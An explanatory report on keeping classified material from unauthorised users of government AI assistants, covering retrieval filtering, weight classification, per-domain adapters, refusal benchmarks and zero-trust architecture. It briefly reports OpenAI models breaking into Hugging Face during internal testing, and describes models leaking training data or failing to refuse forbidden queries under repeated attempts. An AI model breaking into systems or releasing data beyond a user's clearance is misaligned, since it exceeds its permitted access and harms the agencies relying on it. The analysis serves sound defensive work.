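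A correct label does not determine what an authorised reader should be told. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, notes that a perfect record of blocking unauthorised documents does not show what happens when the user is allowed to see a document. For example, a KITE member who needs one date may get a summary that also describes the source.

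### Filtering before or after the search

Many systems search first and check permissions afterwards. Programmers like this because they can add the check without changing the store. But restricted passages have already left the store when the check runs, so a single bug can put them in the prompt. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a finding by Namboothiri that this method exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of basic queries. The problem comes from the order of the steps rather than careless coding, though the exposure rate in a real agency would depend on how much of the collection each user may read.

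Late filtering can also make answers worse. If the search fetches the five closest passages and four come from D3, the filter leaves the model with one. An analyst who gets a thin answer about a busy airfield might guess something is missing. Filtering first lets the search fill all five places from documents the analyst may read.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares three ways to restrict what a search returns. It describes filtering after the search as insufficient on its own, and filtering on labels during the search as adequate if nobody can tamper with the labels. Separate stores are the strongest choice for the most sensitive material, because a search in one cannot return a passage from another. However, they duplicate documents, their number grows quickly as groups overlap, and the platform must merge results for users who may search several stores. The book's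 example system filters on labels during the search, checks again afterwards, and keeps a separate store for restricted records.

KITE documents could have their own store, while D1 and D2 share another with label filters. This is a better plan for KITE than the single index that Wilcom prefers, because a filter mistake alone would not expose D3. A clerk could still load D3 into the wrong store.

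*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes newer schemes that build the access policy into the embeddings. One rotates each group's embeddings differently, so a question closely matches only documents under the same policy. This reduces the need for label filters, but rotation doesn't change the distances between a group's embeddings, so a thief who copied KITE's embeddings could still see which KITE passages resemble one another.

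Some platforms store facts as a network of linked people, places and events. A search can start from a permitted document and follow a link into a forbidden one, for example from a unit named in D2 to a report about the same unit in D3. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a defence called Retrieval Pivot, which checks permission at every link, not only at the start.

### Permissions that are out of date or too generous

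A filter can apply its rule correctly and still give the wrong result if its information is out of date. Suppose an official moves D2 into KITE. The original file gets a new label at once, but the retrieval store still holds copies of the old label. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that such a change affects every passage, so a report cut into 200 passages needs 200 corrections. Until the platform makes them all, the analyst can still get pieces of the report.

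One remedy is to store a pointer to the document's current label instead of a copy, though this adds a lookup to each search. Information about the user can also go out of date. If the platform loads a person's groups when they log in, someone who leaves KITE at noon may keep their access until the evening. This is one reason zero-trust systems check access again for each request.

Shared caches cause a similar problem. A platform could label each saved answer and reuse it only for people whose labels dominate that label. This prevents a leak but can still mislead users. If the analyst asks first, the platform saves an answer based on D1 and D2. A KITE member who asks the same question may then receive that answer without learning that D3 contradicts it. It is safer to reuse answers only between people with identical labels and the same access to the sources. Even then, an unusually fast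 reply may show that a colleague has just asked the same question.

Over-broad sharing is harder to fix because the software is working as configured. In most offices, the person who creates a file decides who may open it, which is called discretionary access control. Zisad notes that owners can accidentally grant access to the wrong people, and that no central office keeps their choices consistent. Someone who shares a folder with the whole department to save time before a meeting may never remove that access.

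Before AI assistants, few people would have found that folder. An assistant that follows existing permissions searches it whenever the subject comes up, and may quote a personnel complaint to someone who asked about staffing. Because this access is authorised, an audit that checks only for unauthorised access will miss it. Agencies need to review old sharing settings before they connect an assistant. They also need labels that file owners cannot override, because under Bell–LaPadula a request must pass the label check as well as the owner's permissions.

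### Why each level still has its own system

Multi-level security (MLS) is the attempt to handle unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work on one system, with each user seeing only what their label allows. The US military has wanted it for decades. Route Fifty's *Code blue for MLS* (1996) called separate networks for each level a cost and logistics burden that the Defense Department wanted to avoid, but judged MLS "undoable with current technology".

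Steve Lipner, who spent much of his career on multi-level systems, explains in Neumann's report why they failed. One problem was that a user who received a Secret message had to go through an awkward declassification procedure to send an unclassified reply, because the reply counted as writing down. Developers could make this easier only by exempting more programs from the rule against writing down, and each exempt program could leak secrets. Meanwhile, computers became cheap enough to give people one for each level. Companies did not handle information as the government did, so they had no reason to buy multi-level systems, and the government did not buy them either.

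Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, tried to build a multi-level system for sensitive data at AT&T about 25 years ago. He gave up because it needed trusted programs "all over the place" to move data between levels, and he had no assurance that the many people writing them would get them right. Bellovin says engineers build security's walls fairly well but struggle with the doors that let information through. Neumann is more hopeful and thinks newer hardware, designed to stop programs from reaching memory they should not, could make a modest multi-level system practical.

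Separate systems also limit the damage from a bad filter. Everyone on a Secret network normally has at least a Secret clearance, so the level check in the airfield example excludes nobody, and only group membership restricts what each user can read. If the filter fails, the analyst may see KITE's secrets, which is serious, but nobody without a clearance sees anything. On a system serving all levels, the same fault could show Top Secret reports to someone cleared only for CUI.

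AI has revived the demand for multi-level security, because separate networks are expensive when each needs its own model, chips and copy of lower-level documents. Collins's *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (2026) reports that the Air Force's AI strategy prioritizes automated multi-level security so that personnel in the field can get information held at different levels. The article, which appeared on a contracting news site and promoted a conference panel on the subject, does not show that such a system works.

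Keeping classification levels apart is harder if a language model has to do it by itself. Designers of multi-level systems tried to keep the trusted part small enough to examine. Lipner recalls one project with about 50,000 lines of code, which seemed a reasonable size at the time. Nobody can examine a large model's weights in the same way. It would be safer to let the filter and the labelling software separate the levels, and to treat the model as an untrusted program that runs at the label of whatever it has been given.

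Agencies might still share some of the hardware. In an older practice called periods processing, one computer handled data at different classification levels at different times, and operators cleared its memory in between. This could suit a model that was not trained on classified data. Its weights would be the same at every level, so operators would need to erase only the prompts, caches and other traces of use, though they would have to be sure they had found them all.

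## Can a model keep clearance levels apart by itself?

A language model's weights do not change when it reads a document to answer a question. Once the platform deletes the prompt that contained D2 and any cached copies, nothing of D2 remains. Training a model on D2, however, changes its weights. Software compares the model's prediction of each next word in the text with the actual word, then adjusts the weights to make the actual word more likely. After enough repetitions, the model may reproduce a passage word for word.

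In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered passages of GPT-2's training text just by querying the model. A model trained on an agency's internal records may likewise reveal them to staff who could not open the originals. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) call this a critical security risk of training on confidential data in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*.

Mistakes are also harder to undo. If a clerk forgets D3's KITE label, correcting the label in the retrieval store protects D3 from the next search. But once D3 is in the training data, relabeling it doesn't change the model's weights, and filtering before retrieval doesn't help because the model can answer without retrieving anything. The agency would have to withdraw the model or go back to an earlier copy that wasn't trained on D3.

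### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the Pentagon had let language models process such data but had not allowed training on it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely, and only with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to start with a trial on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

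A US defence official expected the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* gives the example of a situation that resembles a past event unknown to the public. Retrieval can give a model a few relevant reports, but training might teach it patterns across thousands of them.

Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised the main worry, which was that a model used by the whole department could give people information above their clearance. Mehta did not expect the secrets to reach the public, since the models would be for military use only.

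It is unclear whether any of this training has begun. Harper reported in September that officials planned to run frontier models on the Secret and Top Secret networks, but that does not require training them on classified data. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned", but that platform is not allowed to hold classified information, so its models should not have learned any.

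The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon that lists "Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company must deliver. Refinement could mean further training, though the document does not specify the data. The update covering classified networks, signed on 27 February, has the same heading, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the earlier document was only a draft. They object to a clause about models that rarely refuse requests, not to the heading.

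### What classification should the weights carry?

The existing rules suggest an answer. The 2009 executive order covers information in any physical form, so its rule on derivative classification could extend to trained weights. If it does, Sandhu's rule for combining labels applies to them too:

label(weights) = (the highest level in the training data, every group in the training data)

A model trained on D1 and D2 would be (Secret, no groups), and the analyst could use it. Adding D3 would change the label to (Secret, KITE), and the analyst would lose access to the whole model, including what it had learned from D2. If the training data came from all eight groups in Sandhu's military example, only someone in all eight could use the model. Restrictions on sharing with allies would accumulate in the same way, so one report that no foreign government may see would bar British and Australian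 users from the model.

Under this rule, a supplier that improved its model on Secret data could not take the improved weights back to its own offices. Every answer from the model would also initially carry the weights' label, however harmless the question.

Until there are better tests, the combined label is the sensible default, although it may be too cautious because a model often retains very little of any single document. An official with the authority to classify might test the weights and choose a lower level, but would have to judge what disclosure of the weights could reveal, and nobody can list what a large model has memorised. If testers fail to recover a passage, a better attempt might still succeed. The combined label could even be too low, because a model trained on thousands of Secret reports might support a conclusion that deserves Top Secret.

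### Separate models and separate add-ons

Agencies could avoid the problem by training a separate model for each label. A Secret model would learn from documents up to Secret, a Top Secret model would also learn from Top Secret documents, and KITE would have its own model. This gives a strong guarantee, because a model cannot repeat a report it was not trained on. Each classification level already has its own network and needs its own copy of a model, so most of the extra expense would come from groups such as KITE, each of which would need a full set of weights, its own training runs and chips to run the model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that the department already lacks computing capacity and should choose models sized for their tasks.

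A cheaper method is to share one large model and give each label a small add-on. The usual kind is a LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Engineers leave a matrix W as it is and train two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. An agency can therefore store dozens of adapters in less space than a second model would take.

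*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) summarises AdapterSwap, a scheme that ties each access level to an adapter and combines adapters as users need them. The scheme is also designed to make data easier to remove, since engineers can retrain or discard one adapter without changing the shared model.

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in more detail in *Permissioned LLMs*. They group records into "security domains" by the credentials they require, so D2 and D3 would be in different domains. During training, software sends each domain's records only to that domain's adapter. When somebody asks a question, the surrounding system checks who they are and switches on only the adapters they may use.

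Jayaraman and colleagues prove that the method is correct, meaning that every answer is "relevant". An answer is relevant if the model produced it using only the shared weights and the weights for domains the user may access. The weights trained on D3 are therefore not used to answer the analyst, however cleverly the analyst words the question. The proof assumes that the surrounding system identifies users correctly and that users cannot change their own list of domains. It would also give little protection if a clerk had put D3 in the wrong domain, or if the shared weights had been trained on restricted documents.

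Serving people who are allowed to read several domains is the hard part. Jayaraman and colleagues first switched on all of a user's adapters at once and averaged their effects, but the adapters interfered with one another and performance collapsed beyond two domains. Merging the adapters' weights beforehand worked better for larger numbers of domains, but quality still fell as the number grew. Training a new adapter for each combination of domains worked best.

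Researchers asked the same questions with the right adapters and then with the wrong ones, and compared the results. In one test on short factual questions, with two domains active, the share of exactly correct answers differed by 0.59 for adapters trained on the combination, 0.20 for averaging and 0.18 for merging. The last two gaps were smaller because the combined adapters had lost much of what they had learned and gave authorised users worse answers, not because secrets leaked.

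Ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, and training an adapter for each would take a lot of compute. Real agencies need far fewer combinations, as in Sandhu's military example. Classification levels are easier than groups because they nest, so three levels need only three adapters. Even so, Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps and scales poorly beyond a handful of domains.

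In another test, an auditor tried to tell from the model's responses which domain was active. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the auditor scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the five datasets when one domain was active. This is good evidence that the switching works. It also suggests that an adapter carries a clear trace of its training records, which would make a copy of KITE's adapter worth stealing. Some of the difference between the responses, though, comes from the domains covering different subjects.

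### Sharing the same weights

Other researchers try to let everyone use the same weights. DOMBA, by Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, trains two models on different parts of the restricted data and combines their predictions so that a word is likely only if both models make it likely. Suppose the model trained on D3 gives a KITE code name a probability of 0.9 as the next word, while the other model gives it 0.0001. The combined probability stays close to the lower number, so the code name almost never appears. The combined system still keeps knowledge that both models share, such as how an intelligence report is usually written.

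This limits how much a secret in one part of the data can influence an answer, but the protection weakens if the same secret appears in both parts. Running two models also costs about twice as much as one. KITE members can't get KITE's secrets from the combined system either, so they would still need a retrieval store or another model.

A different approach steers the model's internal activity. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for directions in those numbers that correspond to what a user may or may not be told. In its simplest form, steering adds a multiple of such a direction, v, to the layer's output, h:

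h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a version that handles several classes of permission without further training. The paper argues against dividing up a model's weights on the grounds that privileged knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general ability without harming the model. That objection applies more strongly to dividing existing weights than to adding new adapters. *Permit* (2026) also intervenes in a model's internal representations to control what it generates.

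Steering takes few resources because everyone shares one model, and an agency could add a permission class without retraining it. But D3's contents stay in the weights while the analyst uses the model. If an unusual question produces activity that steering does not correct, the model may still reveal D3. The weights should therefore keep the label (Secret, KITE), which would bar the analyst from using the model at all.

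Training a model to respect permissions has the same weakness. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues) adds a subtle signal to each question, based on who is asking, and trains the model to give sensitive information only when the signal marks an authorised user. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation part of the model's reasoning. In both cases, the same weights serve authorised and unauthorised users, and the protection depends on the model behaving as intended.

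### How well do models follow access rules?

Klisura and colleagues tested whether models respect access permissions on databases, where a correct answer is easy to define. The model receives a question in ordinary language, a description of the database and the user's permissions. It must either write a query in SQL, the standard database language, or refuse.

The researchers adapted two public collections, Spider and BIRD. The Spider version has 153 databases and about 19,600 queries, and the BIRD version has 80 databases and about 35,800 queries. Each database has four roles. The first may see everything, the second only some tables, and the third every table but only certain columns. The fourth may see a few harmless tables and some aggregated figures. A request is allowed only if the tables and columns the user may see are enough to answer it.

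The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model decides whether to allow the request and writes the query in a single step. In the second, one model writes the query and another, the verifier, checks it against the permissions. In the third, they use LoRA adapters to fine-tune a model on examples of allowed and forbidden requests.

Their main measure is the F1 score for refusals. It combines precision, the share of refusals that were justified, with recall, the share of forbidden requests that the system refused:

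F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores below for the first two designs come from prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Spider: one step | Spider: verifier | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: one step | BIRD: verifier | BIRD: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | – | 0.701 | 0.852 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.832 | 0.883 | – | 0.757 | 0.851 | – |
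| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |

The verifier helped every model in the table. It raised GPT-4o-mini's recall on Spider from 0.708 to 0.862, so the model missed about one in seven forbidden requests instead of about three in ten, which is still too many for protecting secrets.

The verifier was also a language model, and the results depended heavily on which one was used. Mistral's score rose to 0.874 when GPT-4o-mini checked its queries. When Mistral checked its own, it scored 0.661, and about half of its refusals were wrong. Adding a verifier did not always help. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.832 in one step when the prompt included worked examples, but only 0.775 after a verifier was added.

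Fine-tuning gave the best score on Spider but a much worse one on BIRD. The researchers had trained the models only on Spider, so what the models learned about refusing transferred poorly to unfamiliar databases and longer permissions. An agency that trained a model on last year's access rules could have the same problem after a reorganisation.

Longer policies made all three designs less reliable. Klisura and colleagues grouped BIRD's policies by length, from an average of about 2,700 characters to about 22,700. From the short group to the long one, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini in one step, from 0.90 to 0.69 with a verifier, and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned Mistral.

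Some of the figures are inconsistent. For long policies, the verifier design has a recall of 97.4% but a leakage rate of 33%, although a system that refuses 97.4% of forbidden requests can let through only 2.6% of them. The precision and recall for the fine-tuned model imply an F1 of about 0.46, not the reported 0.55. The decline with policy length is plausible, but the leakage figures are not reliable.

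Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" but still produced the forbidden query. Others invented a column, such as "user_revenue" where the database had "customer_income", so the query no longer matched anything in the policy. In one case, a user could see the names of employees and departments but not salaries. The one-step model wrote a query for average salaries, and the verifier caught it.

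Performance was worse when the permissions were written for an organisation instead of a database. In a further test, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether to grant a request fully, grant it in part or reject it. On the hardest cases, its average F1 was 0.195 when it decided in one step and 0.253 with a verifier. Organisational permissions are closer to what a government assistant would face, since need-to-know rules are rarely written as a list of database columns.

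All four models are old and far weaker than the ones the Pentagon now uses, so the scores probably understate what a current model could do. Klisura and colleagues cite a separate benchmark, OrgAccess, on which GPT-4.1, a newer model that is now also old, still struggled when several access rules interacted. A current model might refuse correctly almost every time on the same databases, but an agency would still need to know what happens when it doesn't, especially if someone is looking for those cases.

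### Why a check outside the model is different

An ordinary program that compares two labels always gives the same result for the same pair. It does not read the analyst's question, so no wording can make it release D3. Engineers can examine its code, test every combination of labels and correct any fault they find without affecting anything else.

A trained refusal offers only a success rate, and attackers can keep trying. If a model fails to refuse with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is:

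1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a model that refuses 99% of the time would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than this. Testing can't easily rule out rare failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, an agency would need about three million tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to questions like those tested. Jayaraman and colleagues reject probabilistic protection for this reason, writing that "you either achieve access control or not".

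The adapter method belongs with the outside checks, although it works on the model's weights. Ordinary software chooses which weights to load, so the model doesn't decide whether the analyst may see KITE material. Engineers can inspect the software's choice.

The best reply from researchers who build permissions into models is that a label check doesn't take account of meaning. Klisura and colleagues point out that a generative system has to limit what people can infer, as well as which data they can retrieve. The air base's maintenance schedule, fuel order and leave roster would each pass the label check, although together they reveal a secret. A model trained to recognise that combination might withhold the answer or send it to an official. It could also leave out one sensitive detail and answer the rest, whereas a filter would withhold the whole document.

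This is a good reason to train models to be careful, but not to remove the outside check. Klisura and colleagues recommend combining the two. The safest arrangement would let the model withhold information that the labels allow, but never release information that they forbid. If the model then failed to recognise a dangerous combination, the agency would be no worse off than with labels alone.

The simplest precaution is to train a model only on documents that all its users may read. D3 would stay in the retrieval store, where a filter can keep it from the analyst and a clerk can still correct its label. The model would learn less about KITE's work, so KITE members would have to rely on retrieval for that information. If retrieval wasn't enough, the agency could train a separate adapter for them.

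## How does zero trust check each request to an AI system?

A label check can keep D3 from the analyst only if the platform can identify who is making the request. Someone who uses the analyst's unlocked workstation, or takes control of it remotely, gets the analyst's answers. Zero trust is a design for establishing who and what is behind a request, and checking again when something changes. The US government's standard description is NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in August 2020. Under it, designers should treat the agency's own network as no safer than anyone else's.

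Before John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester, DISA and the Defense Department had published a plan based on the same idea. The plan, called "black core", moved security from the edge of the network to individual transactions.

NIST compares a conventional network to an airport. Passengers pass through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is trusted. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoints closer to whatever needs protecting.

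### The three components and what they look at

NIST divides the work among three components, which some products combine:

- The policy engine decides whether to grant, refuse or withdraw access, and logs its decision.
- The policy administrator carries the decision to the rest of the system. It issues the temporary credential for a session and gives the order to open or close the connection.
- The policy enforcement point sits between the user and the resource. It opens the connection, monitors it and eventually cuts it off.

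These components exchange commands over a separate channel from the one carrying users' data. Otherwise, an intruder on an ordinary workstation might be able to order the enforcement point to open.

The policy engine bases each decision on several kinds of information:

- the request, including the resource wanted and the software asking for it
- the person's identity and attributes, such as clearance and groups, and how they logged in
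- the device's health, including its missing security updates and any unapproved software
- the resource's requirements, which depend on the label of its data
- the person's past behaviour, and the time and place of the request
- reports of current attacks

A criteria-based rule requires the request to pass every test, while a score-based rule gives each factor a weight and grants access if the total is high enough. NIST thinks scores that take account of recent behaviour can adapt faster than fixed rules, but a score is a poor way to enforce a label. Suppose identity counts for 0.35, device health for 0.25, behaviour for 0.20 and group membership for 0.20, and the threshold is 0.75. A person who doesn't belong to KITE but has full marks on the other three factors scores 0.80 and gets D3. Like attribute rules, scores should therefore only add restrictions to the label check.

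Recent behaviour matters because a thief with stolen credentials may request only what the account is allowed to access. NIST gives the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If someone using that account suddenly requests more than 100, the system can raise an alert, even though each request would pass if judged alone.

### Following the analyst's question

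The analyst first puts a smart card into the workstation and types a PIN. The card holds a secret key that never leaves it. The identity system sends the card a random number, the card signs it with the key, and the system verifies the signature. A stolen password is useless here, and a thief who steals the card still needs the PIN. Once the account is verified, the platform looks up the analyst's label, (Secret, no groups).

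The policy engine next checks the device. Software on the workstation reports the machine's condition, and the engine compares that report with the agency's records. NIST says a user's credentials are not enough to authenticate a device, so a request should fail if it comes from an unapproved laptop, even with a valid card. A workstation that has missed an important update might get no access, or access only to less sensitive material.

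If both checks succeed, the policy administrator signals a gateway in front of the model to open a session. The gateway is the enforcement point, and the model's server should accept connections only from it. Ideally, the analyst's workstation can find the server on the network only through the gateway.

At this stage the policy engine has approved only the use of the assistant. On a file server, a person asks for a particular file, so one access decision can be enough. An AI assistant chooses the documents itself after the session opens, and nobody knows beforehand that a question about an airfield will match D3. The platform therefore needs a second enforcement point at the retrieval store. Under NIST's principles, permission to use one resource does not automatically extend to another. The assistant passes on a temporary token proving that it is working for the analyst, the store looks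 up the analyst's current permissions, and the label filter lets through D1 and D2.

Each component logs what it did, so investigators can match the policy engine's decision with the question the gateway received and the passages the store released. NIST warns that attackers will also want these records and the access rules, because they show which accounts can reach the most valuable data.

Suppose that 20 minutes later, monitoring software finds an unapproved program on the workstation. The policy engine withdraws its approval, and the policy administrator orders the gateway to close the session. For a less serious warning, it could pause the session and make the analyst log in again. The gateway should be able to stop an answer halfway through a sentence. The platform also has to cancel any searches still running and lock the conversation, which contains passages from D2. It can't take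 back anything the analyst or the unapproved program has already copied.

Under NIST's zero trust guidance, organisations grant access by session and decide when to check again, so they may not check every request. They might check again after a time limit, when a user requests a new resource, or when they detect unusual activity. A chat window can stay open all day, so the data store should look up permissions again for each question.

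### What a perimeter-only network would skip

A perimeter-only network also checks people when they first connect. Unlike zero trust, though, traditional networks then let users and devices move around without further verification, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (DoD OIG, 2025).

Without zero trust, the analyst might notice no difference, since the smart-card login could be identical. But the network would not recheck the workstation's health, put a gateway in front of the model, or close the session when the unapproved program appeared. Any machine on the Secret network with the model's address could send it prompts. An intruder who had taken over a neglected print server could query the retrieval store directly, bypassing the assistant and any filter built into it.

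NIST acknowledges that, even with zero trust, an attacker who has an employee's credentials and work computer may still reach whatever that employee can. Someone who had the analyst's card, PIN and workstation and asked a few ordinary questions a day would probably get answers.

### Model endpoints, service accounts and query volume

An endpoint is the network address to which software sends prompts. The gateway can verify who sent a prompt, but it can detect little about which data the answer will need, because an analyst's prompt for help with a leave request looks much the same to it as one for a list of intelligence sources. Development teams also tend to set up extra endpoints for testing. If one of these connects to the real retrieval store without a gateway, an attacker can use it instead of the protected endpoint.

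Service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, can let users see documents they aren't cleared to read. The retrieval store receives its requests from the assistant, not the analyst. If the assistant logs in with its own account, and that account can read everything, the store will correctly verify the assistant and release D3 even if the analyst isn't allowed to read it. The log will record only that the assistant read it. The store should require both the analyst's token and the assistant's credentials, and release only what both may read.

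In 2020, NIST said that how to verify the identity of software agents that help run zero-trust systems was an open issue. Such an agent might use only an API key (a long password for programs), while a person would need a card and a PIN. An attacker could steal the key or trick the agent into acting on the attacker's behalf. The same risks apply to AI agents that do office work, which need their own identities and limits.

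The number of checks also grows. Roughly 500,000 defence staff use generative AI almost every day. If each asks 20 questions in an eight-hour day and each question needs three decisions, the policy engines must make 30 million decisions a day, or about 1,040 a second, which is manageable. If the store also requested a decision on each of about 1,000 candidate passages per question, the rate would rise to almost 350,000 a second. It makes more sense for the store to fetch the analyst's permissions once per question and compare the labels itself.

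AI also complicates the behavioural checks. An assistant might retrieve 100 passages to answer three questions, so an alarm set at 100 records would go off constantly. Raising the limit to 10,000 would stop the false alarms but would also let a thief copy thousands of records unnoticed. An agency would do better to count questions, subjects and documents separately, and to compare the analyst with other people who use the assistant for similar work. NIST expects any new system to need a period of adjustment while administrators correct wrongly refused requests. An agency would probably need another such period when it introduces an assistant.

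Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who runs DISA, doubts that rogue AI models need separate defences. Of the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing, he said "it doesn't matter if it was intentional or not", because the defences against an AI system trying to get in are the same (Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). This reasoning is reasonable for an AI attacking from outside, but less reassuring for an assistant that already holds valid credentials.

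### The Defense Department's pillars and deadlines

In a defence law for fiscal 2022, Congress told the Pentagon to write a zero-trust strategy, which the department published in October 2022. The strategy sorts the work into seven pillars and two levels of achievement, "target" and "advanced". NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) counts 152 activities, 91 at target level and 61 at advanced level. The target-level activities are spread across the pillars as follows.

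| Pillar | Target-level activities | An example |
|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | Make users prove their identity again periodically |
| Device | 14 | Refuse devices by default |
| Application and workload | 12 | Approve the software and code that may run |
| Data | 17 | Define standards for tagging data |
| Network and environment | 10 | Divide the network into small, separately guarded segments |
| Automation and orchestration | 13 | List existing access policies and develop new ones |
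| Visibility and analytics | 12 | Establish each user's normal behaviour |

The data pillar has the most activities, and several of them depend on tags, the department's word for labels. In one activity, staff tag data by hand. A separate activity in the automation pillar introduces machine-learning tools to help with tagging.

The department gave itself until the end of fiscal 2027 (30 September 2027) to reach target level. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), a set of Pentagon slides, applies that deadline to unclassified and Secret IT systems and sets a fiscal 2032 deadline for them to reach advanced level. According to the inspector general, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for the main Top Secret intelligence network. An AI model on that network is therefore outside the 2027 deadline, although its data is more sensitive.

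### What one activity involves

NSA published its guidelines in January 2026 to help organisations reach target level. They divide the 91 activities into a discovery phase of 14, a first phase of 36 and a second of 41. NSA says they are not mandatory, and organisations may start where they like and work on several activities at once. The guidelines break each activity into tasks, then into processes and actions. They also set out what an organisation needs beforehand and what it should have at the end.

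The first activity is an inventory of users. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) reproduces the department's description, which requires an organisation to list its regular users and its privileged users (those with special powers, such as administrators) and keep the list up to date. The organisation must also flag every application and service that has local users, whose accounts exist only inside that application. Policy will then deny access to anyone not on the list.

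An AI project could easily leave accounts outside the agency's identity system. Suppose the team that built the airfield assistant created six administrator accounts inside the retrieval store during testing and never recorded them centrally. When an administrator leaves, the agency cancels their smart card but not the local account. Even if every check described above worked, anyone with the former administrator's password who could reach the store's login page over the network could still get in. A complete inventory would find those accounts, and the agency could then delete them or bring them under central control.

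### Progress by late 2026

Published figures on the Defense Department's zero-trust progress are old. Its components had completed 14% of target-level activities by February 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Col. Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, called this "a good start, but far from being done".

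In the April 2025 audit, the inspector general examined 11 of 45 component plans and found that only seven had everything Congress required. Some officials explained that they first had to find out what IT equipment they owned. Two months later, the *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that four of 24 defence business programmes had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline.

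In February 2026 the department announced an automated process for requesting access to systems, which replaces a decades-old paper form (DoW CIO's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026)). The Army has also built an AI tool to speed up its own transition to zero trust (Hochenberg's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Identity is a weak point. On 6 November 2026 DISA began looking for a company to build a prototype of a new identity service for the whole department. Mitchell (2026) reports in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* that the current service has fragmented directories and that the component that lets people work across the military services causes "severe latency". Older authorisation methods also prevent the system from evaluating people's attributes dynamically, which is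 a serious fault because zero trust depends on current information.

DISA is responsible for providing this service up to Secret level by September 2027. Companies had until 30 November to respond, which left ten months to choose one, build and test the prototype, and move users across without interrupting military systems. That schedule looks very tight. The department may still meet its formal deadline if it can count the existing service towards the identity activities.

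GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 18 November, examined the zero-trust plans of 22 civilian agencies and found that only five had fully addressed the guidance GAO selected. GAO told several departments, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, to more fully identify everyone and everything that uses their systems. An agency that can't list its service accounts will struggle to control an AI assistant that uses them.

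*Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that 13 of the 22 agencies had documented how far zero trust had advanced on all their most important systems, six had done so partly and three had not done so at all. The headline overstates the result, because GAO was assessing plans and documents. The five agencies may still have work to do, and some of the other 17 may have better defences than their documents show.

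### If the policy engine fails

Critics point out that zero trust makes all access depend on the policy engine and policy administrator, and NIST agrees that this is a risk. Someone who can edit the rules could grant access that should be denied, by mistake or on purpose, and an attacker who took over the policy administrator could approve their own access. An outage of these components could stop an entire organisation from working.

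NIST recommends running copies in several places, restricting who can change the configuration, and logging and auditing every change. Copies protect well against power cuts and attacks that flood a server with traffic, but not against a bad rule, which spreads to every copy. An agency could reduce that risk by requiring a second person to approve changes and trying new rules on a few users first.

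The agency must also decide what the gateway does when it can't reach the policy engine. If the gateway lets everyone in, an attacker can get access by disabling the engine. If it refuses everyone, analysts may lose the assistant during a crisis. For classified data the gateway should refuse new sessions, though it might let existing ones continue for a few minutes. The agency would also need another way for analysts to get urgent reports.

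A perimeter network also depends on a few critical devices, and an intruder who gets past them meets less resistance inside than in a zero-trust network.

### Systems too old to comply

Many government systems can't connect to a policy engine. NIST suggests putting a group of them behind a shared gateway, which checks people before they reach any system in the group. But the gateway may not be able to protect each system separately, so people may see resources they have no permission to use.

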